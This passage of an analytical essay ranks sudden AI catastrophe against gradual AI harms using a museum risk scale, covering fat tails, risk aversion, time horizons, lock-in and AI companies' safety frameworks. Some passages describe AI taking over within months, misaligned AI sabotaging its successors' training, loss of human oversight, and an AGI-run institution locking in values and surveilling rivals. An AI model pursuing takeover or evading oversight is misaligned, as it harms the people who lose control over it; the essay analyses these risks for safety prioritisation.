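People have to use limited data, containing few extreme disasters or none, to estimate how widely future growth could vary. If they knew the spread, they might describe growth with a bell curve, on which extreme disasters are so improbable that they hardly affect the average. Allowing for uncertainty about the spread gives the curve a *fat tail*, meaning that probability falls relatively slowly as outcomes get worse. In the following illustration, the probability is inversely proportional to the cube of the number of times consumption halves.

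| Times consumption halves | Chance | Value of an extra unit | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.125% | 16 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.008% | 1,024 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.001% | about 1 million | about 10 |
| 20 | 0.000125% | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.4 million |

The last column eventually grows without limit, so the average is infinite. Weitzman calls this result the *dismal theorem*. He doesn't take the infinity literally, and makes the average finite by setting a floor below which consumption can't fall. Nobody knows how high the floor should be, because that depends on how much people would pay to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. One set of assumptions puts it at about 1% of today's consumption and another at 0.1%. If consumption otherwise stays at today's level, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% raises the price in the illustration more than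 twentyfold.

The theorem holds only if the uncertainty produces a fat tail, people remain risk-averse however poor they become, and nobody knows of a limit to the damage. Weitzman says that fat tails matter much less when a risk threatens only a small part of what people have. Nordhaus (2010) also emphasises that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Testing the dismal theorem* checked estimates of the cost of carbon emissions from three climate-economy models. Two did not support the theorem, and the third did when the distant future counted nearly as much as the present.

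The theorem can't produce an infinite score on the heritage scale, where nobody can lose more than 100% of the asset. A 3% chance of total loss has an expected loss of 3%, however fat the tail. But Weitzman's assumptions show how easily an assessor could misjudge a partial loss. With η at 2 and the floor at 1%, a certain 3% cut in consumption is only about 0.03% as bad as falling to the floor. A 3% chance of falling to the floor is almost 100 times as bad as the certain cut. An assessor who recorded a 3% fall in income as a 3% loss of everything people value would greatly exaggerate the gradual harm. The same correction doesn't automatically apply to a loss of self-government, which people may not be able to measure in income.

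### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The usual objection to giving extinction so much weight is that it leads to *fanaticism*, in which a tiny chance of saving something vast always outweighs a certain benefit. Suppose the future could contain a trillion people. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 1,000 lives on average, so it beats one that is certain to save 900 people today. If a critic answers that the reduction is only one in a trillion, a supporter can get the same result by assuming a future with a thousand trillion people.

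Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* quotes a critic of Weitzman's theorem who says that biological and technological disasters are even less well understood than climate change, so accepting the theorem would leave us facing endless infinitely bad outcomes. The article adds that anyone who applied this reasoning to daily life would never get out of bed, for fear of slipping in the shower. The shower is a poor example, because people have plenty of evidence about how often such falls kill. The point about other disasters is stronger, because if several poorly understood threats each justified unlimited spending, no one could use the theorem to divide a budget between them.

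The heritage scale avoids fanaticism as long as the asset is fixed. A certain loss of 0.001% a year has a magnitude of risk of 10, so it outranks a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing everything, which scores 9. The problem returns if an assessor defines the asset as the whole long-term future, because any harm that people later repair is then a tiny fraction of the asset.

A 3% chance in 30 years is not tiny. A museum with the lowest level of fire protection has about a 5% chance of burning down completely in that time, and few people would call it fanatical to install sprinklers. The fanaticism objection is stronger against an individual grant, which might change the chance of extinction by only one in many millions.

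Ignoring every chance below some limit, such as one in 10,000, would make the ranking depend on how an assessor divides the risks. A 1% chance of catastrophe would be left out of the ranking if the assessor listed it as 1,000 separate possibilities, each with a chance of one in 100,000.

A different doubt is whether anyone should act on small probabilities that are mostly guesses. Weitzman argues, however, that the more speculative the chance of an extreme disaster, "the less ignorable" it is for a risk-averse person. A rough estimate might, after all, be far too low.

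Funders who prioritise the catastrophes with the highest estimated probabilities will tend to select overestimates. Suppose 100 proposed catastrophes each have a true chance of 0.1%, and each published estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The catastrophes that look most probable will all have estimates of 1%, which is ten times their true chance. Funders can correct for this by moving weakly supported estimates towards the usual figure for similar claims. This is a reason to lower some forecasts of AI catastrophe, but not to treat them as zero.

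Reason also objects that people would notice rapid warming and change course. Weitzman had acknowledged this possibility but thought the long delay between emissions and warming might severely limit it.

Some people would prioritize identifiable victims, whatever the expected losses. A graduate who can't find a first job because of AI can ask for help now, but nobody can name a person safety research will save. Societies often behave this way, for instance by spending far more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of deaths in future accidents. One reply is that a global catastrophe would also kill identifiable people, including the graduate.

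The disagreement is partly about whether to compare people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. Suppose the gradual loss in the base case means that 30% of people each lose 10%. Each of them loses more than the 3% expected loss that a 3% chance of catastrophe imposes on each person. Someone who compares people's prospects in advance could therefore give priority to the victims of the gradual harm, while someone who compares what people would actually suffer would point out that the catastrophe takes everything from everyone. Museum conservators don't face this choice because the objects they protect can't have complaints.

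### How far does risk aversion move the break-even point?

The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* is a way to give bad outcomes extra weight without changing their values. With two possible outcomes, the formula is:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here *p* is the chance of the better outcome, and the function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse, because a 60% chance of doing better is weighted as only 36%.

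Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* gives the example of a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see ten new species or one where she has a 60% chance of seeing 20 and a 40% chance of seeing none. The gamble has the higher expected number, 12, but many people would choose the certain ten. If the 60% chance is weighted by its square, the gamble is worth only 0.36 × 20, or 7.2 species, and they are right to choose the certain ten.

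Squared weights also fit the risk-averse judge in the museum manual. An even chance of keeping everything counts as 0.5², or 25%, so it is as bad as a certain 75% loss. For AI, a 97% chance of keeping everything counts as 0.97², or 94.1%, so a 3% chance of total loss is as bad as a certain 5.9% loss. A certain 3% loss is as bad as a 1.5% chance of total loss, compared with a 3% chance without squaring.

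This halving lowers the break-even frequency score from 2 to 1.7, which matches the median forecast by AI researchers. On that forecast, the two risks are now about equal. The median superforecaster's estimate scores 0.7, which still puts the catastrophe well below the other risk.

Stronger aversion of the same kind doesn't change the result much. When the chance of losing everything is small, raising *p* to the power *k* multiplies the equivalent loss by roughly *k*. Moving the break-even point by a whole point would require a *k* of about 10, and a judge with that much aversion would rather take a certain 99.9% loss than an even chance of losing everything.

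But the manual gives a number for only one point on its risk-averse curve, and other curves pass through the same point. A judge who regards a chance *q* of total loss as equal to a certain loss of q^0.415 would also treat an even chance as equal to a certain 75% loss, but would react much more strongly to small chances.

| | Expected loss | Squared weights | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss as bad as a 50% chance of total loss | 50% | 75% | 75% |
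| Certain loss as bad as a 3% chance of total loss | 3% | 5.9% | 23% |
| Chance of total loss as bad as a certain 3% loss | 3% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

On the steeper curve, the catastrophe outranks the gradual harm even with the superforecaster's estimate. An assessor therefore has to ask people about chances close to the ones in the decision, not just about an even chance, though people's intuitions are probably least reliable there.

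With a steep curve, an assessor also can't score each row of a risk register separately. If the assessor split the 3% chance of catastrophe into ten separate routes, each with a 0.3% chance, each route would be as bad as a certain 9% loss. The ten scores would add up to a 90% loss, instead of the 23% for the undivided risk. Anyone who uses such weights has to apply them to the whole range of possible futures at once.

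The comparison also assumes that the gradual loss is certain, which is seldom true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI gradually removes 30% of the asset and a 90% chance that it removes nothing. The expected loss is again 3%. With squared weights, the asset is now worth 0.7 + 0.9² × 0.3, or 94.3% of its full value, so the risk is as bad as a certain loss of 5.7%, almost the same as the 5.9% for the sudden catastrophe. So risk aversion gives a sudden harm much extra weight only when the gradual harm is fairly predictable.

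Many economists and philosophers think weighting risks this way is irrational, because it can make a person's choices inconsistent. Suppose the birdwatcher first tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she will see 20 species whatever she chooses, and if it lands tails, she will visit the reserve she has picked. With squared weights, picking the safe reserve is worth 10 + 0.5² × 10, or 12.5 species. Picking the gamble gives her an 80% chance overall of seeing 20 species, which is worth 0.8² × 20, or 12.8. Before the toss she prefers the gamble, but if the coin lands tails, she will want to switch to the safe reserve. A defender can answer that it is reasonable to care about the whole range of possible results, and that the coin toss changes that range, but the birdwatcher would still need a way to keep to her plan.

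Explaining her caution may not require special weights. A commenter on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, a forum post with a similar example, suggested that a birdwatcher might choose the safe reserve because of how she would feel if she saw no birds. If so, a day without birds is worse for her than the species count implies, and the value assigned to it should be lower.

### Can caution count against preventing extinction?

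Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes favours preventing extinction only if extinction is one of them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that a long future could contain vast misery as well as vast happiness. Efforts to prevent extinction make a long miserable future more likely as well as a long happy one.

Suppose a long happy future is worth 1, a long miserable one is worth −1, and both extinction and a long future that is neither good nor bad are worth 0. With squared weights, the value of humanity's prospects is:

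−1 + (chance of avoiding misery)² + (chance of happiness)²

The table compares a world with no risk of extinction to one with a 10% risk, which makes each long future a tenth less likely.

| | No extinction risk | 10% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | 20% | 18% |
| Neutral future or extinction | 70% | 73% |
| Long miserable future | 10% | 9% |
| Expected value | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Risk-weighted value | −0.15 | −0.14 |

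The risk of extinction makes things worse by expected value but slightly better with squared weights, because the reduced chance of misery then outweighs the reduced chance of happiness. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew concludes that people who judge actions by their effects on the very long-run future should use a risk-sensitive theory, and that such theories sometimes recommend bringing extinction forward. He expects many readers to treat this as evidence against the moral assumptions that led to it.

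The result also depends on how likely the different futures are. If the neutral future is impossible and happiness is still twice as likely as misery, the risk-weighted value is −0.11 without the risk of extinction and −0.15 with it. Preventing extinction is then the cautious choice as well. Anyone using Pettigrew's argument therefore has to estimate the chances of happy, neutral and miserable futures, for which there is even less evidence than for the chance of extinction.

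Buchak holds that when we choose for others, we should avoid risk by default, out of respect for how they might feel about it. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* answers that nobody knows how to extend this respect to choices that affect who will exist. If some people live only in the happy future and others only in the miserable one, neither group faces a gamble between the two. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that our actions can change how future people feel about risk, so they have no fixed attitude for us to respect. These objections undermine one reason for caution on behalf of future generations, but not the view that a cautious attitude is correct in itself.

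*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* also argues that even a very cautious person needn't hasten extinction, because it might be better to reduce the risks that future people will face. The figures in the table support this reply. With no risk of extinction, cutting the chance of a miserable future from 10% to 5%, and raising the chance of a neutral one by the same amount, raises the risk-weighted value from −0.15 to about −0.06. Adding a 10% chance of extinction instead raises it only to −0.14. A cautious funder would therefore have a strong reason to try to prevent permanently bad futures, such as a worldwide dictatorship sustained by AI, whether they arrive suddenly or gradually.

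## Do the time horizon and the links between harms change the ranking?

The AI scores so far mostly cover losses over 30 years, the period the Canadian Conservation Institute recommends for most assessments. A museum with a 100-year mandate or a manager with a ten-year plan may choose a different *time horizon*, the future date at which an assessor counts the losses. The Institute describes this date as the moment when today's owners hand the asset to the next ones.

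### Ten years or a hundred

A colour that has completely faded can't fade further, so assessing the risk over a longer period lowers its score. In the manual's example, the fading is complete after ten years, B is 3 and C is 4. An assessor who looks ten years ahead gives it an A of 4 and a magnitude of risk (MR) of 11. One who looks 100 years ahead gives it an A of 3 and an MR of 10, because the same damage is spread over ten times as many years.

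Rare events have the same score on either horizon because their chance grows with the period. An earthquake that comes once in 500 years has a 2% chance of happening in ten years and about an 18% chance in 100, so its A is about 2½ on both. Visitors in ten years may therefore wish the museum had dealt with the lighting first, while visitors a century from now would rather it had prevented fires and thefts.

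A single date is a crude way to balance the interests of different generations. Economists often use a *social discount rate* instead, giving each year slightly less weight than the year before. In *Social discount rate*, Michalski (2008) applied the idea to the value that collections have for future generations. The manual, which Michalski later co-wrote, mostly uses time horizons rather than discounting.

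The two approaches have similar effects. Suppose light will destroy all of one object's value after ten years, while an equally valuable object faces only the risk of a destructive fire, which occurs on average once in 140 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the first object loses about 74% of its total discounted value and the second has an expected loss of about 19%, so light is almost four times as large a problem as fire. At a rate of 0.5%, the losses are 95% and 59%, so light is only 1.6 times as large a problem.

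### A danger confined to the next 20 years

The manual's rule for rare events works only if the hazard rate is constant. That assumption is reasonable for museum fires, which are about as likely in the tenth decade as in the first if nobody changes the building. The danger from AI could rise and then fall. People might learn to control very capable systems within a couple of decades, or fail to, and either way most of the uncertainty would be resolved.

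Suppose an AI catastrophe that would destroy everything has a 10% chance of happening in the next 20 years and no chance of happening after that. The average expected loss is 0.5% a year over a 20-year horizon (an MR of 12.7), but 0.1% a year over a 100-year horizon (an MR of 12). An assessor who followed the rule and kept the score at 12.7 would be assuming a 10% chance in every 20-year period, which adds up to a 41% chance within a century, about four times the original estimate.

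The gradual loss in the base case removes 0.1% of the asset each year, or 3% in 30 years. Its score on longer horizons depends on what happens after year 30.

| Time horizon | Catastrophe, 10% chance within 20 years | Gradual loss that continues | Gradual loss that stops in year 30 and is permanent | Gradual loss that people repair by year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 12.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
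| 30 years | 12.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 100 years | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.5 | No remaining loss |
| 300 years | 11.5 | 12.0 | 11.0 | No remaining loss |

If the gradual loss continues at the same rate, it equals the loss from the catastrophe at 100 years and is three times as large at 300. If it stops in year 30, the catastrophe remains the larger loss at every horizon. A distant horizon lowers the rank of the gradual harm in the museum because fading finishes early, and it can lower the rank of the sudden harm with AI because that harm also finishes early.

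### Will the danger pass?

A *time of perils* is a period of unusually high existential risk, and many people who worry about AI believe we are living in one. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some limit how they use it and survive, while others perish. EA Forum's *Time of perils* cites the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that the period will probably last only a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect people against natural disasters. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has examined the hypothesis as a reason for putting existential risk ahead of other causes.

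The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on it. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

value of the future = v × (1 − r) / r

At a 20% risk per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

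Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't affect later centuries. They raise their chance of surviving the century by *fr*. If they survive, they gain this century and the expected future after it, together worth *v/r*. The benefit is *fr* × *v/r*, or *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more to prevent but shortens the expected future that prevention would save.

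The result changes if the danger passes. The next table assumes a 20% risk in each century of the perilous period and shows the value, in centuries, of reducing the present century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
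| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the danger never passes, the same reduction is worth 0.1 centuries. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, and will have a long and happy life if they survive, should be extremely careful for those two days. If they faced that risk every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time they had.

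Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall quickly or far enough. People who think existential risk is high usually attribute it to new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains in much detail how. Thorstad considers greater unity as one example. Some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would protect at most 20 times as many people as they do. That could make governments care more about survival, but not by the factor of thousands that the argument may need.

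Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail, using a model of economic growth, that people should spend more on safety as they become richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technological progress rather than consumption, and that societies may not spend as sensibly as the model requires. Safety research can also create dangers, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. Settling other planets would protect people against natural disasters, but an AI system that could take over the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six from all sources.

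These replies are persuasive against the idea that safety will come by itself, but they leave out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for example by helping one authority control every other threat. Thorstad sets this argument aside as too complicated for the paper, which leaves a large gap for anyone assessing AI. Even a small chance that the danger will pass can greatly raise the value of reducing risk. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a two-century period followed by a risk of 0.1%, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20%, should value the same reduction at about 1.7 centuries, 17 times its value under constant risk.

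### What the forecasts of November 2026 change

For AI, the dangerous years may be very close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean AI so capable that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

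Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. The group has changed its forecasts before. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

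All these dates are for abilities, not catastrophes. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay described a slow failure caused by pursuing measurable goals, but *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. This is a more direct warning, though Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics.

Suppose an assessor still puts the total chance of catastrophe at 10%, but thinks half of it falls in the next three years and half in the following 17. The expected loss is then about 1.7% a year for the first three years (MR 13.2) and 0.3% a year after that (MR 12.5). The 20-year average of 0.5% a year would understate the loss in the first three years by a factor of more than three.

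On a 30-year horizon, however, the catastrophe scores 12.5 whether the danger comes in 2028 or 2050. An earlier date affects that ranking only if it changes the total chance of catastrophe, perhaps because people would have less time to make the systems safe. Errors in the dates matter much more on a ten-year horizon, which would exclude the catastrophe entirely if the dangerous period began in 2040.

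### Could a gradual loss become permanent?

The length of the future does not change the ranking of two harms that both last forever. If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, a permanent loss of 3% of each future century's value removes 0.12 centuries' worth of expected value. Cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth, to 18%, saves 0.1. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, the figures are about 19 and 16. The permanent loss is 1.2 times as large in both cases. If people repair the loss by the end of this century, it removes less than 0.03 centuries' worth of value, however long the future is.

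*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) explains how advanced AI could make losses permanent. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A feature of the world is *locked in* once its long-run outcome is much less uncertain than before. Human extinction is one example, but the permanent survival of democracy would be another, so lock-in is not always bad.

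*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution run by AGI could pursue its aims for millions of years if it controlled most of the world's economic and military power. Laws and constitutions can't settle every future case, and the people who interpret them have aims of their own, but such an institution could store entire minds that hold its founders' values. It could correct copying errors digitally and keep copies in many places, so that no local accident would destroy them all. To decide a difficult case, it could start a fresh copy that hadn't had a chance to change, or consult many copies and follow the majority. It could also use its power to watch everyone else closely enough to prevent them from building a rival.

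The paper argues that this is feasible, not that it is likely. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen set of values, and failure could lead to permanent rule by misaligned AI instead. People might also refuse to create an institution that they couldn't alter later. The mechanism fits some gradual harms better than others. A government that no longer needs its citizens could use it to stay in power. No central authority preserves lost skills or public distrust, so later generations may find those easier to reverse. Values might still become fixed without anyone planning it if technology stopped advancing and people stopped dying of old age.

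On a very long horizon, an assessor can calculate the expected loss from lock-in by multiplying its probability by the share of future value it would destroy. A one-in-three chance of permanently losing 3% of that value is then as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. But a regime that lasts for millions of years might destroy much more than 3%. If it destroyed 30%, a 3.3% chance of lock-in would be enough to match the 1% chance of extinction. The assessor therefore has to estimate both how likely lock-in is and how bad the resulting world would be, and the size of the harm today is a poor guide to the second.

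The time of perils could end because one institution becomes powerful enough to stop everyone else from building weapons of mass destruction. That would greatly reduce the chance of extinction, but the institution would be well placed to lock in its own values. The same event could make a long future likely and make it worse, so an assessor who assumes a safe future when scoring extinction shouldn't take for granted that it will also be free when scoring gradual harm.

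### Adding losses or multiplying what remains

To find the total risk to a museum, the manual adds the expected losses from each cause. This counts some losses twice, because a fire can't destroy value that has already faded. If *p* is the chance of total loss and *g* is the share of value that a gradual process removes, and the two are unrelated, the expected share that remains is:

value kept = (1 − p) × (1 − g)

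When p = g = 0.5, the expected loss is 75%, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% remains. Adding the two losses would give 100%, which wrongly implies that nothing could survive.

The difference hardly matters for small risks. In the base case, where p is 0.1 and g is 0.03, adding the two gives a loss of 13%, while the correct figure is 12.7%. Conservators who work to the nearest half point on a logarithmic scale can safely ignore an error of that size.

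Multiplying also doesn't change the order of the two risks. Removing the catastrophe would save p(1 − g), and removing the gradual process would save g(1 − p). The first is larger whenever p is larger than g, which is also the test when the losses are added. But multiplying does change the ratio between them. With p at 0.5 and g at 0.3, p is 1.7 times g, but removing the catastrophe would save 2.3 times as much as removing the gradual process.

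The formula also shows that each kind of work makes the other more valuable. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point saves 0.7 points if the surviving world would keep only 70% of its value, and a full point if it would keep all of it.

William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025) compare a similar pair of quantities, survival and flourishing. Measuring flourishing against the best future people could achieve, instead of against what they have now, greatly changes the comparison. Suppose people have a 90% chance of surviving, and the future they can then expect is worth 30% of the best one. Eliminating extinction risk would add 0.1 × 0.3, or 3% of the best possible value. Achieving the best future would add 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, 21 times as much.

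That ratio depends heavily on the figure of 30%. Someone who thinks any free and prosperous world would achieve 90% of what is possible gets 9% for each problem, making them equally large. The 63% also includes everything that people might fail to achieve for reasons unrelated to AI, so it can't all be counted as gradual AI harm. Survivors could still improve a disappointing future, unless it is locked in. A museum assessor avoids this dispute by measuring losses from the collection as it is today, but then failing to acquire something wonderful never counts as a loss.

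### When gradual harm makes a catastrophe more likely

In Kasirzadeh's scenario the two harms are linked, because years of damage leave society unable to withstand a shock. Neither the manual's sum nor the simple product includes such a link, but adding one is easy.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 4% in a society with no gradual harm, and each unit of *g* adds 0.2 to it:

p = 0.04 + 0.2g

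If g is 0.3, p is 0.1. Reducing g by one percentage point improves the world in which people survive, which is worth 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. It also lowers p by 0.002, which is worth 0.002 × 0.7, or 0.0014. Ignoring the link would therefore undervalue the work by 0.0014, about 16% of the direct benefit.

Sixteen per cent is less than 0.1 points on the logarithmic scale. Even if the gradual harm caused the entire 10% chance of catastrophe, and that chance rose in proportion to the harm, the indirect benefit of reducing the harm would be only 26% of the direct benefit. When gradual harm is already large, the main reason to reduce it is therefore the damage it does directly.

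The link matters more when the gradual harm is small. In the base case, g is 0.03 and p is 0.1, so the catastrophe ranks first. For removing the gradual harm to save as much as removing the catastrophe, the gradual harm would have to be responsible for a share of the catastrophe risk equal to:

1 − g/p = 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 70%

If the chance of catastrophe were 5%, the share would be 40%. The same prevented disaster counts on both sides of this comparison, so the two savings can't be added together. Putting a modest gradual harm first because it leads to disaster therefore requires a strong claim about how disasters happen. That claim might be true of a breakdown like the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it is much harder to believe of a superintelligence that could defeat even a healthy and united society.

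The link may also have a threshold, as in the earlier example of doctors who lose the ability to work without AI. When the harm is far from the threshold, reducing it a little would barely affect the chance of disaster, but near the threshold the same reduction could matter much more than 16%.

### What would count as evidence for a link?

Museums have many examples of slow neglect leading to sudden loss. The Canadian Conservation Institute traces one chain from a lack of money to a lack of training, then to careless staff, pests and holes in the objects. It also describes factors that magnify small events. For example, a short circuit may do little harm in one gallery but burn down another, depending on whether the cases are flammable and the room has sprinklers.

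Conservators can quantify such links by estimating each step before and after the neglect. If the sound roof in the manual's rainstorm example decayed until it leaked in every severe storm instead of one in ten, the objects beneath it would get wet ten times as often in the same weather.

An assessor could treat human oversight of AI in the same way. Suppose human reviewers catch 80% of an AI system's dangerous mistakes, but after years of relying on automated checks, they catch only 64%. The share they miss rises from 20% to 36%, so a one-fifth decline in their ability to catch mistakes nearly doubles the number they miss. If half of the original catastrophe risk came from missed mistakes, the total risk would rise by 40%.

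The Polish doctors' unaided detection also fell by about a fifth, which makes the assumed decline plausible for a skilled task. That result is not evidence about people who supervise AI systems, or about how often an undetected mistake would lead to catastrophe. Liu and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, give reasons to expect a link between social damage and disaster, but they don't estimate how strong it is. The 0.2 in the formula is also an assumption.

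Researchers could learn more from smaller shocks by measuring how quickly hospitals, power companies and local governments recover when an AI service fails, and comparing organisations that kept their manual skills with ones that didn't. Organisations that keep those skills may also be better managed in other ways, so the comparison would be most informative if researchers also followed the same organisations over time.

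The link could even be negative. Near-universal surveillance is one of the gradual harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it might also help police catch someone building a biological weapon. If g stands for lost privacy, a higher g could therefore lower p. An assessor who uses one figure for all gradual harm would miss this, so each kind of harm needs its own link.

### When a catastrophe speeds up gradual harm

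Museum disasters often keep damaging objects after the emergency ends. According to the Canadian Conservation Institute, a fire can expose objects to heat, pollutants and the wrong humidity, then to water and *dissociation*, the loss of objects or of the information that identifies them. Some of this damage builds up over months. A small flood can also cause slow damage if a museum lacks the staff or the plans to dry its archives before mould grows.

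A survivable AI disaster could have political consequences of the same kind. After a cyberattack on the power grid, a government might introduce permanent surveillance, or let AI systems run the grid because people had reacted too slowly. In the earlier register, a weapons or cyberattack disaster that kills a million people every 24 years had an MR of 9.7. If each disaster also led to emergency powers that permanently removed 1% of the asset's value, the MR would rise to 11.6, and almost all of the loss would be political. If only one disaster in ten had that result, the MR would be 10.7.

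The assessor should enter this loss in only one row and also consider helpful responses to the attack. If governments responded by agreeing on stricter controls for dangerous AI systems, those controls could prevent a worse disaster later, and the assessor would have to subtract that benefit from the score.

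## Where does AI safety effort go now, and where should more of it go?

No public accounts show how AI safety money or staff time is split between sudden and gradual harms. The best record of current priorities is AI companies' safety frameworks, which name the dangers each company will test for before releasing a model. A company that lists a danger has to design tests for it and make someone responsible for the results, so the frameworks indicate where effort goes, though not how much.

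### What the companies track

The leading American developers set out their priorities in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | How bad the harm must be | Dangers tracked | Slower social harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Outside the framework |
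| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Left to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, with a lower tier for "significant" harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Manipulation only, as an exploratory category |

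OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing harm. The harm must be severe enough, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

A slow slide into permanent lock-in would meet that last condition, because it would be irremediable. But it would probably fail the measurement condition, since researchers have no usable measure of lost human influence. Unemployment that people can later reverse would meet the measurement condition but fail the last one. Each condition makes sense for a company deciding what to test before a release, but together they favour sudden harms. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now deals with it in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigns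 and investigating misuse.

Anthropic defines catastrophe broadly enough to include a slow breakdown of global systems, but its thresholds concern weapons, sabotage and automated research, so such a breakdown might not trigger any of them. The sabotage threshold does cover one slow route to disaster, because it applies to AI systems that could irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe, for example by interfering with how a company trains their successors. Sudden harms can be left out too. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic removed cyberattacks as a separate category in February 2026, although it still tests for them.

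Google DeepMind explicitly considers how quickly a harm would develop when it decides how much protection is worth paying for. It recommends the same security for a highly manipulative model as for one that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. But it argues against much costlier measures, partly because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. This is sensible if people notice the harm while they can still undo it. Davidson's argument for postponing work on gradual harms depends on the same condition.

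A company may list a danger and still do little to protect against it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Measures against loss of control were especially weak, with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do.

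Most of the companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had listed yet. This matters especially for gradual harms, which may not look like a distinct danger until they are well advanced. The scores are for written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

### Longer lists in law and science

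New laws in California and New York have lowered the threshold for a catastrophe to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with such laws, so it covers much smaller disasters than the company's *Preparedness Framework*. It also adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

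The thresholds of 50 deaths and a billion dollars apply to a single incident. If an AI tool helped criminals steal $50 from each of 20 million people in separate frauds, the victims would lose a billion dollars in total, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold.

Developers of the most advanced AI models can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes this wider search as a structured process in which companies list risks using what they know about the nature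 and sources of each one.

The wider search can include gradual harms. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes, and METR's sample framework (2025) mentions economic security and freedom of expression. But a company decides for itself whether its model poses any of these risks, whereas it can't skip the four on the short list.

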